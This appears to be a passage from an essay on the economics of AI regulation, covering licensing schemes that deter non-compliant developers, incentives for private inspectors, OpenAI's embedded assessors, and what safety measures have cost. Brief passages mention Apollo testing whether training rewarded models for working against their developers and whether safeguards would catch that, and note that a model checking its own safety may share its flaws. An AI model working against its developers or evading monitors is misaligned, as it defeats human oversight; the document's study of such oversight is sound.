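### Rules that unsafe developers would avoid

A regulator that can't see whether developers comply might still design a rule under which only compliant developers want to enter the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible. In the paper's model, the regulator charges an entry fee and offers licences that cap the price a provider can charge, based on how its AI model does on a random test.

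For example, suppose the fee is 90 and a licence allows revenue of 100 if the model passes the test and nothing if it fails. A provider expects a profit and enters if its model passes more than 90% of such tests, and expects a loss and stays out if it passes fewer. The regulator therefore does not have to determine which providers' models exceed that rate.

The scheme can fail if the law uses a checklist with a separate threshold for each kind of test, because a provider can then comply without improving its models. Suppose there are two kinds of test, the regulator picks one at random, and the law requires a pass rate above 85% on each kind. One model passes 80% of the first kind and all of the second, and another does the reverse, so neither complies on its own. But a provider that sends each query to one of the two models at random passes 90% of both kinds and complies.

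Under any licence, the mixture's expected revenue is the average of what the two models would earn. A licence that makes the mixture profitable must therefore also make at least one of the non-compliant models profitable, so no set of licences can attract every compliant provider and deter every non-compliant one.

Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind exists if and only if the set of non-compliant results is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (blending non-compliant models never produces a compliant one). In the example, a regulator could remove the loophole by requiring an average above 92.5% across the two kinds of test, but this would also reject an honest provider whose single model passes 90% of each.

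Rare disasters cause a further problem. Suppose the only evidence is whether a catastrophe happens within the year, and the rule excludes any provider with a risk of 1% or more. The fee must leave a provider with a risk of exactly 1% no expected profit, so it has to be at least 99% of what the licence lets a provider earn in a year without a catastrophe. Even a perfectly safe provider could then keep only 1% of its revenue. A workable rule needs evidence that appears much more often than catastrophes do.

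The theorem assumes that providers know how their models will perform, care only about expected profit and are unaffected by one another. But a developer in a race might accept an expected loss to stay ahead. Singh and colleagues' experiments concern fairness and reliance on irrelevant features of the data, which are much easier to test for than loss of control.

### Paying the inspectors

A government without enough expertise could license private companies to carry out inspections. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model such a market in *Both Eyes Open*. Every AI company has to work with a private regulator, which chooses whether to invest in good detection. The company sees that choice before it decides how safe to be.

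Suppose good detection costs a regulator 1, and a regulator that doesn't pay for it never catches anyone. If the government pays a bounty for each violation found, a regulator with good detection deters the companies it inspects, so it finds no violations, earns no bounty and loses 1. Regulators therefore stop investing in detection, and companies stop being careful.

Bova and colleagues recommend *vigilant incentives*, in which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. If the payment is 3 and good work costs 1, a good regulator makes 2, while a careless one makes nothing if the government discovers its misses. If the government discovers only one in ten, a careless regulator makes 2.7 on average, and the payment must exceed 10 for good work to be more profitable. Unsafe AI development may leave no trace for years,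 so the real rate of discovery could be low.

High payments also have a disadvantage when AI is less dangerous than people fear, because well-funded regulators then slow companies down for little benefit. Bova and colleagues find that private regulators still balance these errors better than a government that inspects companies directly. Their model has 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn from the success of others, a much larger market than the one for frontier AI.

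Outside inspection has begun on a small scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the access of an employee.

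Apollo's questions include whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether safeguards would detect models doing so. The answers could help a regulator decide whether a company has passed, but they don't provide a quantity to charge for. California's approach is similar, because government bodies verify companies' claims about their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains this approach and concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems.

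### What safety has cost so far

Most of the figures for frontier AI come from the developers themselves, and none of them is a marginal cost per unit of risk.

Anthropic's main figure is its delay of at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times) reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $3.8 billion every six weeks. The delay cost Anthropic less than that because its current products stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Any lost sales will come later, when the next model arrives late.

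A developer can also use the restricted compute for other projects. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, or $4.3 billion over six weeks, but a restriction would not waste all of that. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, its compute for models of that class fell by 59.2%, while its compute for other models rose by 17.2%, according to OpenAI figures cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The cost of a restriction is therefore the difference in value between the work it stops and the work that replaces it, which only the developer can judge.

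An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches). The prospectus also suggests that falling behind is damaging. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down on its own beyond admitting evaluators.

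Anthropic's share price is also a poor measure of what the delay cost. It rose by about 7% on the morning the delay was reported, but index funds had to buy the stock that day. Responsible practices may help with recruiting, which would lower their net cost. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one such practice.

OpenAI says its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers and that the company won't pass this on to customers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The system covers the riskiest work. If that work uses a quarter of a developer's compute, monitoring adds 5% to its total compute bill, and if it uses three-quarters, monitoring adds 15%. The same practice can therefore cost two developers very different amounts. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, and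 Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it shifted resources towards safety. The changes in chip allocation don't measure that shift, because the other models that gained compute were not necessarily safety projects.

Official estimates of compliance costs mostly concern other kinds of rule. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That estimate covers applications such as software for screening job candidates, and predates the duties legislators added for general-purpose models. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) reports that California put the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. It also cites an estimate that quality requirements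 raise the price of concrete for nuclear plants by 23% and of steel by 41%.

Averages like these don't show how costs differ between developers, and those differences determine the waste from a uniform standard. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show the differences either, because they measure different precautions in different units. Smaller companies might provide better evidence, since Lawfare reports that some startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds in state laws spare them extra costs.

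### Cost forecasts and cheaper compliance

Forecasts of a rule's cost have often been too high. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the forecasts for 28 regulations with later findings. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only 3.

For rules from the American environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of the cost per unit of improvement were often accurate, and the inaccurate ones were too high about as often as too low. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules achieved less than expected, for example when some companies failed to comply. But for rules that used economic incentives, unit costs were consistently lower than forecast, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason. The sulphur dioxide market fits this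 pattern, since some forecasts of the marginal cost were many times the eventual price.

Forecasts for AI could err in the same direction, especially if they rely on figures from companies that oppose a rule. But Harrington and colleagues counted direct costs, and a developer may be hurt most by falling behind competitors, which a forecaster could easily leave out.

AI may make some compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future systems to run safety evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators with little human help. They propose *automatability triggers*, under which a regulation takes effect only once AI tools can bring compliance costs below a set level. Legislators could then pass a rule early without imposing its full cost on small companies. O'Keefe and Frazier still expect some costs to remain. They are probably less optimistic than the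 law professor Paul Ohm, who thinks most regulation will eventually impose no burden at all.

If the rule takes effect only once compliance costs fall, the government again has to rely on information that developers hold privately. A developer that wanted to delay the rule would have reason to report that compliance was still expensive, so the government would need to test the compliance tools itself or rely on someone with no stake in when the rule takes effect. The danger could also arrive before the tools are ready. And if a developer uses its own model to check that model's safety, a flaw in the model may also affect the check.

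Automation helps most with paperwork and testing. It can't shorten a waiting period required by law, and a developer loses more by waiting as its models take over more of its research.
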